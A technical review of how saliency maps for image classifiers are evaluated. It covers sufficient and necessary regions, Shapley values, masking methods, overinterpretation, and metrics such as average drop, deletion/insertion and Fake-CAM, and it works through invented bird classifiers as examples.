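How Kim and colleagues subtract the maps may put CAM at a further disadvantage. By their definition, each CAM map is divided by its own highest value, so the maps for two species are on different scales. In the toy network, the goldfinch's map becomes 1 on the head and 0.08 on the rest of the bird, and the canary's becomes 1 on the entire bird. Subtracting one from the other gives 0 on the head and 0.92 on the rest of the bird, which is the reverse of what it should show. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that subtracting finished Grad-CAM maps gave noisy pictures, and that subtracting the weights before drawing the map gave clean ones. A CAM baseline that subtracted the weights first might have scored higher. CALM avoids the problem because all its maps are probabilities on one scale. This is a real advantage of the design, but it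 gives little reason to think that the maps locate one network's evidence better than the other's.

One result in the paper supports CALM-EM without using attribute labels. When Kim and colleagues blurred the pixels each method ranked highest, accuracy fell most for the CALM variants on CUB and OpenImages. The drop was also largest for CALM-EM on ImageNet, but by a smaller margin.

### Scoring maps part by part

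Other researchers use part annotations to score maps, often without asking which alternative the network had to rule out. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, keep the part of a map above half its peak and give every part of the object an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Recall is the share of a part that the map marks. Precision is the share of the marked area that falls anywhere on the object, since there is no separate map for each part. A map of the invented bird that marks only the head scores 1 for the head and 0 for the body and tail, while a map of the whole bird scores 1 for all three. On PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined parts, the median score of Grad-CAM maps was 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for VGG-16, an older and less accurate network.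 The scores show which parts a map leaves out. As a grade, however, they penalize a map for every part it doesn't fully cover, so a correct map of a single decisive part would score poorly.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, propose a measure that doesn't require full coverage. Their keypoint emphasis ratio divides the average saliency in small circles around a bird's annotated keypoints by the average saliency on the rest of the bird. A ratio above 1 means that average saliency is higher around the keypoints. They used it to compare two vision transformers, both fine-tuned to classify CUB photographs. One was pretrained to classify them and the other to describe them in words. With maps that combine attention and gradients, the ratio was 1.13 for the classification-pretrained network and 1.22 for the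 caption-pretrained one, although the latter was slightly less accurate (84.7 per cent against 85.7).

Kibria and Lafond call the keypoints "discriminative parts", but CUB uses the same 15 points for every species because they are easy to name, not because they distinguish species. The ratio would be just as high for a map that favoured parts two species share. It also excludes everything outside the bird, so a map can pass the keypoint test with most of its saliency on the background. Kibria and Lafond found that 56 to 69 per cent of the saliency fell there, depending on the network and the saliency method.

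Researchers can also train a model to do well on keypoint scores. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* uses a model that predicts named attributes and has a separate attention map for each of 12 bird parts. The attention maps pointed to the right part 8.0 per cent of the time without training on the keypoints and 70.4 per cent with full keypoint supervision. The higher score shows that the model learned to place its attention where people had marked the parts, but it does not measure how much of the information behind each prediction came from there.

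Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, directly measured whether the features a pretrained vision transformer computes at one part of a bird contain information only about that part. They trained a simple classifier to predict attributes from the features at one part. If features at the head contain information only about the head, they should predict wing colour poorly. Part specificity is the average precision with the right part's features minus the average precision with the wrong parts' features. For DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, it was only 0.019 on CUB, which means that features from the wrong part predicted attributes almost as well as features from the right one.

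Some of this comes from the birds themselves, since head colour often predicts wing colour. To separate that correlation from leakage inside the network, Aniraj and colleagues ran the same network with each part isolated from the others from the first layer on. Specificity on the birds rose to 0.070. On photographs of faces, where hats are only weakly related to smiles, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. They found the same pattern in every network they could test both ways.

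This result complicates reading a map as a list of parts, because a high score at the head in these networks means that the features stored at that position mattered, and those features may describe the wing. The experiments did not include CALM or convolutional networks, but CALM's $z$ is also a position in the last grid, where every entry is computed from a wide patch of the photograph. A cue that CALM places at a bird's head may therefore include information from further back on the bird.

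## Sufficient regions, necessary regions and redundant evidence

A photograph often contains more evidence for its label than a classifier needs. If a bird's head and tail are each enough to identify it, a map of either one alone is accurate but incomplete. Whether the head matters also depends on the experiment, because a classifier may recognise the bird from the head alone and still recognise it when only the head is removed.

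### Keeping a region and removing it

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define one region for each experiment. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. Write $\Omega$ for the whole image, and let $v(R)$ be 1 if the classifier keeps its answer when it sees only region $R$, and 0 if it does not. Then

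$$R_{\text{suf}}=\arg\min_{R\,:\,v(R)=1}|R|,\qquad R_{\text{des}}=\arg\min_{R\,:\,v(\Omega\setminus R)=0}|R|.$$

The smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region can look very different. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region showed little more than parts of one seal's whiskered face. Dabkowski and Gal thought that even a person would find it hard to recognise, but the classifier was over 90 per cent confident that it was a seal. The smallest destroying region was much larger, because it had to cover the evidence from all the seals.

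A region is *necessary* if every sufficient region contains it. Suppose that a sufficient region stays sufficient when more of the image is revealed (monotonicity). Hiding a region then changes the classifier's answer exactly when that region overlaps every sufficient region, since otherwise some sufficient region would remain fully visible. A single part is therefore necessary exactly when hiding it alone changes the answer.

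A sufficient region is minimal if removing any part of it makes it insufficient. One image can have many minimal sufficient regions of different sizes, so a minimal region is not necessarily the smallest.

### One bird and three classifiers

Suppose the invented bird's head (5 squares), body (30) and tail (5) are each either fully visible or fully hidden. The first classifier outputs "bird" if the head *or* the tail is visible. The second does so only if *both* are visible. The third recognises birds by their complete outline, so it needs all three parts. In the table, the score is 1 for the output "bird" and 0 otherwise, and sets of three numbers refer to the head, body and tail in that order.

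| | Head or tail | Head and tail | Whole outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient regions | the head; the tail | head with tail | whole bird |
| Necessary parts | none | head, tail | head, body, tail |
| Smallest destroying region | head with tail (10 squares) | either one (5 squares) | head or tail (5 squares) |
| Score lost by hiding one part | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Score from showing one part alone | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
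| Shapley values | ½, 0, ½ | ½, 0, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| IoU of all minimal sufficient regions with the bird | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

For the first classifier, hiding one part at a time gives every part a score of zero, so an occlusion map would be blank even though the answer depends entirely on the head and tail. For the second classifier, hiding one part at a time identifies both parts, but showing one part at a time gives every part a score of zero.

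Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a well-known attempt to avoid this dependence on a single experiment. SHAP, one of the methods that Somani and Prasad tested, estimates them. The Shapley value of part $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the parts:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

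where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts. Three parts have six possible orders, and the head comes before the tail in three of them. With the first classifier, the head changes the answer to "bird" in exactly those three orders, because by the time it appears in the others the tail has already done so. With the second classifier, the head changes the answer only in the other three orders, when it completes the pair. Its value is 3/6 = 0.5 either way, and the same reasoning gives the tail 0.5.

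So two classifiers can have the same map of Shapley values but behave in opposite ways when part of the bird is hidden. Someone who sees high scores on the head and tail can't tell whether the classifier will still recognise a bird with its head behind a branch. The values are correct, but a single number per part doesn't show how the parts combine.

*Complete explanations* have the same limitation. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the term for a minimal region that is both sufficient and necessary. If "necessary" means that removing the whole region changes the answer, the complete explanation for both of the first two classifiers is the head and tail together.

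The first two classifiers never use the body. Even the union of all their minimal sufficient regions covers only 10 of the bird's 40 squares, an IoU of 0.25, and adding the body to the map would be a mistake. For the third classifier, the whole bird is the only sufficient region, so the map should cover all of it. But its smallest destroying region is just the head or the tail, with an IoU of 0.125. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' complaint about "bits and parts" would be fair for a map of that region.

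Shapley values can also make the third classifier look as if it mainly used the ends of the bird. If software spreads each part's ⅓ evenly over its squares, each head square is six times as bright as a body square, only because the body is six times as large as the head.

### Finding the regions in a real network

Checking every region of a photograph is impossible. Even a coarse grid of 49 patches has more than 500 trillion combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, therefore let a mask $m$ take any value from 0 (remove the pixel) to 1 (keep it) and improve it step by step using gradients. Write $x_m$ for the masked image and $f_c$ for the network's output for class $c$. Their "deletion game" and "preservation game" are

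$$\min_m\ \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(x_m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_m\ \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c(x_m).$$

The goal of the deletion game is to lower the classifier's output by removing as little of the image as possible, which corresponds to finding the smallest destroying region. The goal of the preservation game is to keep the output high while retaining as little of the image as possible, which corresponds to finding the smallest sufficient region.

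Fong and Vedaldi mostly played the deletion game, which looks for the smallest part of an image that can be blurred to stop the network recognising the object. Blurring only part of the object was often enough, such as a Pekinese's face or the upper half of a truck. In their masks for photographs of animals, the eyes were more important than the feet in all 76 classes. They didn't expect masks of such small regions to do especially well at localisation, but their best box error on ImageNet was 43.1 per cent, lower than Grad-CAM's 47.5 per cent.

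The number $\lambda$ trades mask size against the network's output, and nobody knows what the right exchange rate is. A different $\lambda$ gives a different mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by fixing the area first. For each share $a$ of the image, they look for the smooth mask that gives the highest class score, and then take the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level $f_0$:

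$$m_a=\arg\max_{\lVert m\rVert_1=a|\Omega|} f_c(x_m),\qquad a^*=\min\{a: f_c(x_{m_a})\ge f_0\}.$$

In their experiments, $f_0$ was the score of the original image, and they tried areas between 5 and 80 per cent. At 5 per cent, the masks picked out a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk. At 20 per cent, they came much closer to covering the whole object. The same method applied to the same network can give a discriminative part or a whole object, depending on how much area the user allows.

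Fong and colleagues also tested for monotonicity, meaning that showing more of an image never lowers its score. In 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, larger masks never scored lower than smaller ones, as long as both were below the area $a^*$. This is weaker support for monotonicity than it sounds, because there are few smaller masks to compare if $a^*$ is small, and the test doesn't cover masks above $a^*$. In one photograph of a porcupine, a region of about 15 per cent scored higher than the full image, so showing the rest of the picture must have lowered the score. The relations between sufficient, destroying and necessary regions hold only approximately for such a network.

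### Several sufficient regions in one photograph

The first invented classifier has two separate sufficient regions. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) investigated how common this is in a real network, VGG, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and counted a set of patches as sufficient if the class probability stayed above 90 per cent of its original value with all other patches hidden. To avoid trying every combination, they used beam search, which starts from the patches that a saliency map ranks highest, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the best few combinations at each step.

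A sufficient region of 10 patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, was found in 80 per cent of the images. Regions of that size taken from Grad-CAM maps were sufficient for only about half of the images. Grad-CAM maps therefore often fail to identify the smallest sufficient region, at least on a grid this coarse.

The number of separate sufficient regions in a typical image is less clear. With the widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions if no two may share a patch, and 4.51 if two may share one patch. But they also report that, under the stricter rule, 79 per cent of images have only one region, 15 per cent have two and 3 per cent have three or four. Those percentages imply an average of about 1.2, which doesn't match the reported 1.87. They also imply that about 18 per cent of images have at least two separate sufficient regions. The true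 share could be higher, because a search that starts from a saliency map can miss regions the map ranks low, and wider searches did find more.

A *structured attention graph* displays the network's behaviour as an "or" of "ands". For example, an image of a goldfinch might keep its label if patches 1 *and* 2 are visible, *or* if patches 3 *and* 4 *and* 5 are. The graph starts from three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region, it shows what remains after removing one patch, with the new class probability. This continues until the probability falls below 40 per cent.

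To test the graphs, they recruited 60 engineering students and divided them into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs and chose which of two partly hidden versions of each the network would classify with more confidence. Guessing would average five correct answers. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for I-GOS, which optimises a mask using integrated gradients. A later account of the study, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), adds that both kinds of heatmap lowered accuracy slightly, but not significantly, compared with no explanation. It suggests that a single map may have misled people into thinking there was only one explanation.

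The task suits the graphs, since the question was about hidden patches and the graphs show what happens when patches are hidden. Still, the study tests the expectation, based on the table of three classifiers, that a user with a single heatmap can't predict what a network will do when part of the evidence disappears. Forty more students used reduced versions of the graphs. Those who saw only the sufficient regions, without the steps below them, did significantly worse than those who saw the full graph, so the benefit can't come only from showing several regions.

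*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps the same definition and the 90 per cent threshold, but searches over superpixels, which are small areas of similar colour, instead of square patches. It collects as many minimal sufficient regions as the search can find.

### Hiding and revealing together

A mask that only has to preserve an answer can stop at the head when the tail would do as well, and a mask that only has to destroy an answer can stop at the head when the classifier needs both. Dabkowski and Gal therefore ask one mask to do both jobs. They minimise

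$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m)+\lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(m)-\log f_c(x_m)+\lambda_3 f_c(x_{1-m})^{\lambda_4}.$$

The first term penalises ragged masks and the second penalises large ones. The third is small when the classifier recognises the class from the kept region, and the last is small when it can't recognise the class from everything else. For each of the first two invented classifiers, the smallest region that makes the last two terms small is the head and tail together. This region excludes the body, and each of its squares belongs to some minimal sufficient region.

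They trained a second network to draw these masks in a single pass. A region that is both sufficient and necessary for the classification can be larger than the object. For classes such as "ski", their masks included the surroundings, and they suggest that the classifier needs this supporting evidence because a ski is hard to recognise by itself.

They also proposed a measure of whether the marked region is both small and sufficient for the classifier to recognize the class. They crop the photograph to the tightest rectangle around the region, enlarge the crop to the classifier's input size and compute $\log(\max(a,0.05))-\log p$, where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the class for that crop. Lower values are better. With GoogLeNet, their masks scored 0.318, compared with 0.284 for boxes drawn by people and 1.366 for the whole image.

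The rectangle favours the human boxes, so this result supports covering the object less than it seems to. In the invented image, the head and tail fill only 10 squares, but the tightest rectangle around them is the bird's full box of 40, so a map scores no better for leaving out the body. Enlarging the crop also makes the object bigger than it was in the photograph the classifier originally labelled.

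Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested whether using both objectives improves the masks. They trained a network to draw masks for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three goals, alone and in pairs. The first was to keep the classifier accurate on the visible region. The other two were to lower the probability of the correct class, or to make the classifier as undecided as possible, when that region was removed. They also compared a fixed classifier with one they kept retraining on masked images, as Żołna and colleagues had done.

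The best pair of goals was for the classifier to be accurate on the kept region and uncertain on the rest. With a fixed classifier, this pair gave a box error of 35.7 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for any single goal. With retrained classifiers, the best single goal gave 34.0 per cent and the best pair 33.4 per cent. Combining goals therefore helped more with a fixed classifier, which is the relevant case for explaining a particular network.

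Phang and colleagues chose among the methods by localisation error, so "best" here means best at matching boxes drawn by people. The experiment therefore supports using both goals to find object boxes, though on the finer PxAP measure one single-goal version scored 64.2 and no pair in that comparison scored above 60.9. The invented examples give a separate reason to want both goals when explaining a classifier.

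### A score for sufficiency and size

Many tests of saliency maps hide or reveal pixels and ignore how much of the image a map marks. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lets needlessly large maps score well. It also objects to tests that penalise a map because the classifier can still recognise the image from the unmarked pixels. If the evidence is redundant, the map may be one of several valid explanations.

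Their measure, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), splits the map at a threshold $\alpha$ into marked and unmarked pixels:

$$\mathrm{MSI}=\tfrac12\Big[(\mathrm{Show}_{>\alpha}-\mathrm{Show}_{\le\alpha})+(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{show}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{hide}})\Big]-\text{share of the image marked}.$$

$\mathrm{Show}_{>\alpha}$ is the classifier's accuracy given only the marked pixels, and $\mathrm{Show}_{\le\alpha}$ is its accuracy given only the rest. The two AUC terms average the accuracy as pixels within the marked region are added or removed in order of importance. The unmarked pixels stay hidden while these terms are computed, so redundant evidence there can't keep the accuracy high and worsen the map's score.

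In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, two maps of a handwritten digit score almost the same on the usual insertion test, at 0.981 and 0.986, although the first marks 24.7 per cent of the image and the second 88.7 per cent. Their MSI scores differ much more, at 0.617 and −0.019 respectively.

The invented classifiers show how the measure treats partial maps. Suppose each map is 1 on the squares it marks and 0 elsewhere, and no classifier labels a blank picture "bird".

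| Map | Head or tail | Head and tail | Whole outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Head and tail | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Whole bird | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In every column, the highest-scoring map marks exactly the parts that can matter. For the first classifier, a map of the head alone would score the same as a map of the tail alone. The head is a minimal sufficient region, but it scores lower than the whole bird because the tail is left over, which makes the first bracket zero. MSI is therefore higher for a map that marks all the redundant evidence than for one that marks a single sufficient region. The perfect map for the third classifier scores only 0.60 because the correct region is large, so scores can't be compared across classifiers.

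Singh and colleagues also built a method, Learnable Adapter eXplanation (LAX), to do well on this measure. It adds a small network to a frozen classifier and trains that network to produce compact masks from which the classifier can still predict the correct label.

| MSI score | Moving digits | CUB birds | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAX | 0.582 | 0.180 | 0.007 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.091 | −0.019 | −0.225 |
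| Finer-CAM | −0.027 | −0.023 | −0.206 |

LAX should score higher than other methods on a measure close to its training objective, so its lead is not independent evidence that it explains the classifiers better. The scores also depend on the threshold, and Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the one that gives the highest MSI. LAX also learns from the correct labels. When a classifier is wrong, LAX is trained to find pixels that would lead it to the right answer, which doesn't explain why the classifier gave the wrong one.

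Finer-CAM may score low simply because it is designed to highlight the features that distinguish a class from similar ones, and the classifier may be unable to recognise an image without the features those classes share.

### Explanation or artefact

Some minimal regions are so small and scattered that people can't see anything in them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that contain nothing meaningful to people. They studied CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, each so small that five per cent of it is about 51 pixels. They repeatedly hid the pixel whose loss lowered the classifier's confidence least, and the last pixels left formed the final subset.

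The table gives the accuracy of one network design, ResNet20, in per cent. Guessing would give 10.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5 |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3 |

Four people who tried to classify 100 images from the selected pixels averaged 19.2 per cent accuracy. The networks were, on average, slightly more confident on these subsets than on the full images, which is another failure of monotonicity.

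On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9.1 per cent of an image's pixels to be at least 90 per cent confident, and those pixels clustered near the image's edges. In a pizza image they lay mainly on the plate and table, and in a traffic light image they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels in these subsets carry real statistical signals, because new networks trained only on those pixels learned to classify new images almost as well as networks trained on full ones (fourth row of the table). On ImageNet, Inception v3 trained on 10 per cent of the pixels reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.5 for the original. This is their reply to the objection that the subsets are artefacts. A picture with 95 per cent of its pixels missing is unlike anything the original network saw in training, so its confidence there may be a poor guide to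 how it handles complete photographs.

One weakness of this reply is that the selection procedure used the first network's answer to choose the pixels in every image, including the test images. The positions of the selected pixels could therefore reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to use the positions regardless of what the pixels show. Random subsets can't reveal the answer this way, so the 50.3 per cent they reach is the safer estimate of how much class information a few pixels contain. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining 42 points comes from the pixels' content.

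When Carter and colleagues tested one ResNet18's sufficient subsets on a second ResNet18, also trained on full images, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 25.8 per cent. The subsets are therefore closely tied to one trained network. This could be because they are adversarial patterns, or because different networks rely on different cues, which is how Carter and colleagues interpret it. They also found that correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones, even though the network was less confident about the misclassified images. The size of a minimal region is therefore some evidence of how the network handles the full photograph.

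Optimised masks can create artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that was supposed to hide a cup but instead added swirls along its rim, and another that left a pole in place and added sharp marks to the sky. Both made the network fail without removing the object. Dabkowski and Gal made a nearly invisible mask that stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. These masks show where the optimiser added misleading patterns, so it would be wrong to read them as maps of the original evidence.

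The usual remedies are to blur the hidden pixels instead of blacking them out, to require smooth masks, to shift the mask slightly at random and to vary what replaces the hidden pixels. The choice of replacement affects the results even when the mask is made of coarse patches. When Shitole and colleagues used blur instead of black, small regions were sufficient for more images, possibly because black patches create false edges that disturb the network. The size of the smallest sufficient region therefore depends partly on how the researcher hides the rest of the image.

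Requiring a mask to be smooth rules out swirls and speckles, but it would also rule out an accurate map of a classifier that really uses scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues argue that methods designed to match people's expectations can hide this kind of fault. A smooth region that looks like a bird's head may look that way partly because the method excluded the alternatives.

A better check is whether a region still matters under changes that the search did not use. Fong and Vedaldi found their masks with blur, simplified them into plain shapes, and applied them to 5,000 images using blur, a constant colour and random noise. The class probability fell quickly with all three. One mask for "chocolate sauce" surprisingly marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring a plain box around the spoon lowered the probability more than blurring the jar did, and the training photographs appeared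 to contain more spoons than jars. A swirl on the rim of a cup would probably fail such tests.

Logicians define sufficiency more strictly. *MiSS* (2026), a paper on classifying three-dimensional shapes, explains that a classical "sufficient reason" must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A goldfinch's head that keeps its label on a blurred background might fail this test, because the label could change if the rest of the picture were filled with lorries. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) notes that the logical version is practical to compute only for monotonic or linear models, which rules out ordinary image classifiers. The paper therefore looks for pixels that preserve the classification by themselves.

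That looser standard also varies between studies. Shitole and colleagues require 90 per cent of the original probability, and Carter and colleagues required 99 per cent confidence for their smallest CIFAR-10 subsets. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) requires only that the top label stay the same, and acknowledges that the network's confidence in that label can be very low. A region that barely keeps "goldfinch" ahead of 999 other labels may be much smaller than one that keeps the network nearly certain, so the region's size depends on the standard as well as the photograph.

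## Tests that remove or reveal parts of the image

Researchers can test a saliency map without human-drawn outlines by hiding or revealing the pixels that the map ranks highest and recording how the classifier's score changes. Some of these tests favour large maps, and others favour small or scattered ones, for reasons that have little to do with the classifier's evidence. They are therefore not a neutral way to decide whether a map of a bird should cover the whole bird or only its head.

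### Five common measures

Three of the measures use the map as a mask. The researcher scales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each pixel of the image by its value in the map, so that low-scoring areas go dark. Write $y_i$ for the classifier's probability for the class on the full image $i$, and $o_i$ for its probability on the masked image. Then

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i},\qquad \mathrm{AI}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[o_i>y_i],\qquad \mathrm{AG}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{\max(0,\,o_i-y_i)}{y_i}.$$

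Average drop (AD) is the mean relative loss of probability under the mask, so lower is better. Average increase (AI) is the percentage of images whose probability rises, and average gain (AG) is the mean relative rise. If masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25 per cent. If it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the drop is zero, the image counts towards the average increase, and the gain is 12.5 per cent.

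Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Let $p_{\text{del}}(t)$ be the class probability after removal of the highest-scoring share $t$ of the image, and $p_{\text{ins}}(t)$ the probability after that share has been revealed on a blank or blurred picture. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 p_{\text{del}}(t)\,dt,\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 p_{\text{ins}}(t)\,dt.$$

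A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The table shows how each measure scores maps for the invented classifier, which outputs "bird" whenever the head or the tail is visible. Every map is 1 on the squares it marks and 0 elsewhere. Each part of the bird appears or disappears all at once, when the test reaches that part's last square. The third column is a variant of average drop, used in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), that masks the image with the inverted map. A large drop is good in this column because the mask hides what the map marked.

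| Map | Average drop | Drop with inverted map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only (5 squares) | 0% | 0% | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Head and tail (10) | 0% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Whole bird (40) | 0% | 100% | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Whole image (100) | 0% | 100% | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

Average drop is perfect for all four maps, so it can't distinguish between them. If showing more of an image never lowers the classifier's score, adding pixels to a map never worsens its average drop, and a map of the whole image always has a perfect one. The inverted version does reveal that the head-only map leaves out the tail, but it also favours large maps, because they hide more of the image when inverted.

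Deletion and insertion scores are given as ranges because the formulas don't specify how to order parts of the image with equal values. A flat map of the whole bird scores 0.10 on deletion if the software removes the head and tail first, and 0.40 if it removes the body first. For the head-only map, the order of tied parts can change the deletion score from the best possible to the worst.

A map gets the lowest deletion score by ranking first the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, and the highest insertion score by ranking first the smallest region that is enough to produce it. For the classifier that needs the bird's whole outline, a map gets the best deletion score, 0.05, by ranking the head or the tail first. To get the best insertion score, 0.60, it must rank the whole bird above the background. Deletion can therefore reward a map that peaks on one small part even when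 the classifier uses the entire object.

Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks parts of the image, so neither measures how much of the image the map seems to mark. Singh and colleagues therefore built a size penalty into MSI.

### A map of almost the whole image

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the weakness of average drop with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. It contains no information about the classifier, and the masked image is almost identical to the original. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are their percentages for ResNet-50.

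| Method | Average drop (low is good) | Average increase (high) | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 14.10 | 53.51 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |

Fake-CAM has by far the lowest average drop. Its average increase is close to 50 per cent because a negligible change to an image raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. A high average increase can therefore come from a map that barely changes the image. In Poppi and colleagues' results, Fake-CAM beats the real methods on average drop for all six networks tested, but Score-CAM has a higher average increase for two of them, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Poppi and colleagues nonetheless write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both measures for all six.

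Deletion and insertion do expose the fake map. Almost all of its pixels are tied, so their order contains no useful information and the two scores are nearly equal.

In *Visual interpretability*, Sicre reports a second set of scores for Fake-CAM, from work on Opti-CAM, a method he helped develop. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM's average drop was 0.8 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM scored 28.1 on deletion and 50.7 on insertion, a wider gap than Poppi and colleagues found. Sicre's deletion test replaces pixels with black, while his insertion test starts from a blurred image. Since Fake-CAM's map doesn't rank pixels in a useful order, most of the 22.6-point gap probably comes from the difference between black and blur.

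Fake-CAM also scored well when compared with human-drawn annotations. It had the best pixel F1 score, at 57.7 per cent, against 50.4 for the best real method. In the standard pointing game it scored 99.8, against 70.0 for the best real method. It had the lowest box error, 54.0 per cent, because a box around the whole picture counts as correct whenever the object fills at least half of it. It scored below Grad-CAM on another box measure (47.9 per cent accuracy against 56.2), perhaps because that measure uses each method's best threshold. It came last on the energy version of the pointing game, which is the same measure as relevance mass accuracy.

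The pointing score of 99.8 is hard to explain unless ties were counted in the map's favor. Sicre does not state the rule for ties. If the software had picked one of the tied pixels at random, the hit rate would have been about the average share of the picture that the object fills. That share is well below 99.8%, since the box results show that fewer than half of the objects filled even half of their picture. If the software had picked the first tied pixel in reading order, the pixel would have been near the top-left corner and usually outside the object. Most likely, a map scored a hit if *any* of its highest pixels fell inside the object, and a map that highlights nearly the whole picture would almost always pass that test.

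### Penalties for size

Average gain is one remedy, because a near-complete image changes the probability very little and so can't produce a large gain. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM's average gain was 1.6 per cent, compared with 17.6 for Grad-CAM and 26.6 for Score-CAM. The metric distinguished Fake-CAM from real methods less clearly on a vision transformer, where Fake-CAM scored 0.4, the same as one real method and higher than Layer-CAM's 0.2.

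A map produces a gain when it hides things that lower the class probability. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a mask that hides the cat will probably raise the probability of "dog", whether it shows the whole dog or only the face. Maps can therefore score well by leaving out competing evidence, even if they don't leave out unnecessary parts of the object. Dividing by $y$ also gives a great deal of weight to images that the classifier was unsure about. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a gain of 100 per cent, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 counts as 10 per cent. Dividing by $1-y$ instead would measure the rise as a share of the largest rise possible.

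Poppi and colleagues proposed an explicit penalty for size. Their score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Complexity is the average brightness of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and the one the same method produces for the masked image. Average drop is expressed as a fraction. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its components is. Fake-CAM's complexity of nearly 1 makes one component close to zero, which reduces its ADCC to 0.01 per cent, compared with 75.27 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

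For the head-or-tail classifier, assuming perfect coherency, ADCC is 0.98 for a map of the head, 0.96 for the head and tail, 0.82 for the whole bird and 0 for the whole image. Here ADCC is highest for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's answer. Including the tail lowers the score, although the tail is evidence that the classifier would use if the head were hidden. MSI ranks the head map and the head-and-tail map in the opposite order.

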